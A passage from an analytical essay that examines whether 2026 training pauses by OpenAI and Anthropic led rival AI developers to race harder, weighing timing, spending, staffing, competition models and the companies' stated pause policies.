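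Two of OpenAI's rivals said that they had slowed down too. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that his company had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns.

### Anthropic delays its next model

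On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the longest voluntary delay, which moved the start of pretraining for the company's next model from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes AI legislation and describes steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

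Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. Its current models remain available, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on later ones.

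Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). This matters for measuring effort because a developer that postpones its largest training run can use the time to find better methods, so its final model may be late by less than six weeks.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. If investors had expected rivals to use the delay to take Anthropic's customers, the price should have fallen. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and their price had already swung widely.

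### What rivals did in the following weeks

Rivals kept releasing models during and after the September pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before it ended. A company can't train and test a frontier model in ten days, so neither model can have been developed in response to the pause. The companies could have brought the release dates forward because of it, but neither appears to have said that it did.

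Anthropic released its record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 in November, late enough for OpenAI's pauses to have influenced the final stages of work on it. But the release is poor evidence that Anthropic worked harder, because the company was already releasing a new version every few months, with Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 by 1 September.

The financial evidence is also unclear. Both of OpenAI's training pauses took place in the third quarter, but Anthropic's spending on computing was already growing fourfold a year. Anthropic then raised $81 billion by selling shares on 19 November, which gives it far more money to compete with, but Karpf had described preparations for the sale before the September pause.

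Staffing is the only area in which a rival clearly changed course. Anthropic moved engineers out of capability work after OpenAI had resumed training and while OpenAI was releasing new models. In the simplest version of the theory, a close rival with a chance to get ahead should have moved engineers into capability work.

OpenAI first responded to Anthropic's delay within hours, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. They don't appear to have announced a matching delay or a faster schedule. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers had reliable ways to control them.

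Staff at both companies were meanwhile discussing larger steps, including keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of still more advanced ones. More than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions had spoken to reporters by 24 November, according to Exame. Neither company had decided to take such steps for its whole next generation of models. Keeping models off the market would end some of the visible competition, but the companies could still compete in private.

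### What would count as racing harder

The evidence would be convincing if a rival changed its plans after learning about a pause and companies with no reason to respond did not make the same change. For example, the rival might bring forward a large training run, sign a contract for more computing power than it had budgeted for, raise its spending forecast, or move staff from safety to capabilities. A document giving the pause as the reason would be even stronger evidence.

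In the all-pay example with a narrow leader, the second developer's expected effort hardly changes when the leader stops, going from 0.49 to 0.48. The third developer's rises from 0 to 0.45, which accounts for the whole increase in the remaining developers' total effort. If OpenAI and Anthropic are almost level, then in theory a pause by one of them should have its largest effect on developers further behind.

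Even a large response would be hard to see over such short periods. OpenAI's two training pauses covered about 25 of the third quarter's 92 days. If its rivals had reacted at once, and as strongly as the theory predicts when a narrow leader leaves for good, their combined effort over the quarter would have been roughly 25 percent higher in the all-pay auction and 4 percent higher in the lottery. Spending that grows fourfold a year rises 41 percent a quarter, so an outsider could easily mistake either response for normal growth.

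In practice, rivals could not have reacted so quickly. Companies plan data centres and order chips many months ahead, and they can't hire and train a research team in 11 days. They could move existing computers between projects, but outsiders rarely see such decisions.

Capability scores are no better as a test. At the recent rate of progress, an 11-day pause sets a developer back about 0.4 points on Epoch AI's index, and a six-week delay sets it back about 1.6. Both differences are well within the uncertainty around a single model's score.

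Rivals also need to know that a developer has stopped. OpenAI's September pause became public only after several days, and the company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A rival relying on public announcements would have thought for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused, so any extra effort in that period would have been a response to a pause that had already ended. Rivals may have heard more through private channels, which makes the timing even harder to interpret.

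The July incident led OpenAI to pause, but it also gave every other developer a reason to reconsider its own safeguards. When Anthropic and Meta slowed down, they may have been responding to the incident, to pressure from staff and politicians, or to OpenAI's pause. Shared alarm over the incident could also have hidden any temptation rivals felt to race harder.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers thought that much of the increase came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic might therefore have made faster progress in the autumn even if OpenAI had not paused.

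None of this shows that the theory's prediction is wrong, because the prediction is about what happens when a contestant leaves and the others have time to adjust. In 2026 the paused developers were expected back within weeks, kept selling their existing models and continued much of their research. Rivals would not visibly race under those conditions, even if they would respond strongly to a permanent stop.

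### What developers say they would do

Longer stops haven't happened, but developers have said what they would do if one did. These statements express only intent. A company has reasons to sound cooperative in public, and it can change its policy when a stop occurs.

Lawfare quotes Anthropic as expecting that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". This is a prediction rather than a binding promise, but it implies that, under the right conditions, a rival's pause would lead Anthropic to put less effort into new capabilities. The exclusion principle predicts the opposite, that the remaining contestants would put in more effort.

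Anthropic's formal policy is more guarded. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense for a company that fears losing its place, because a short pause is less risky with a large lead. But in a contest that is close to winner-take-all, a permanent stop by the leader could raise total effort when its lead is large.

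In November Anthropic delayed its next model even though it had no clear lead, which was more than the policy required. This is some evidence of its intentions, because Anthropic gave something up by delaying and OpenAI had not promised to do the same.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's safety requirements, allows OpenAI to adjust them if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's.

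The clause concerns a rival's carelessness and doesn't cover a rival's pause. But if a careful leader paused and a less careful developer took its place at the frontier, that developer's releases could give OpenAI grounds to relax its own rules. OpenAI may change or drop the clause, because it was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

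Amodei's first essay on the subject, published in September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests he expected a company that slowed down alone to lose some of that advantage.

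Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company also develops frontier models, responded favourably. Zuckerberg was less persuaded and implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had taken a different position in July, joining Amodei, Pachocki and more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories in asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

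These answers suggest that most of the leading companies would rather slow down together than stop alone. A report summarised by Fudan University likewise proposes a pause that takes effect only if frontier laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped.

Acting on such conditions is hard partly because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about this already discourages them from cooperating on safety. Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support.

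Verification is also incomplete. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given outside evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, said in October that they had not verified the company's repairs. A developer that will stop only if it can verify that its rivals have stopped may therefore wait a long time.

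Amodei writes in his second essay that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices more strongly, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the all-pay auction used to show the exclusion principle, a leader far ahead has the opposite effect because it discourages its rivals. If Amodei is right, the leader's example and the progress it makes possible outweigh that discouragement, and the others could slow down if the leader stopped permanently.

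Amodei does not conclude that Anthropic should stop. He calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that developers can build it safely. Zvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain this belief, and asks whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. His answer would show whether Anthropic continues mainly because it fears rivals, or would keep going even if they all stopped.
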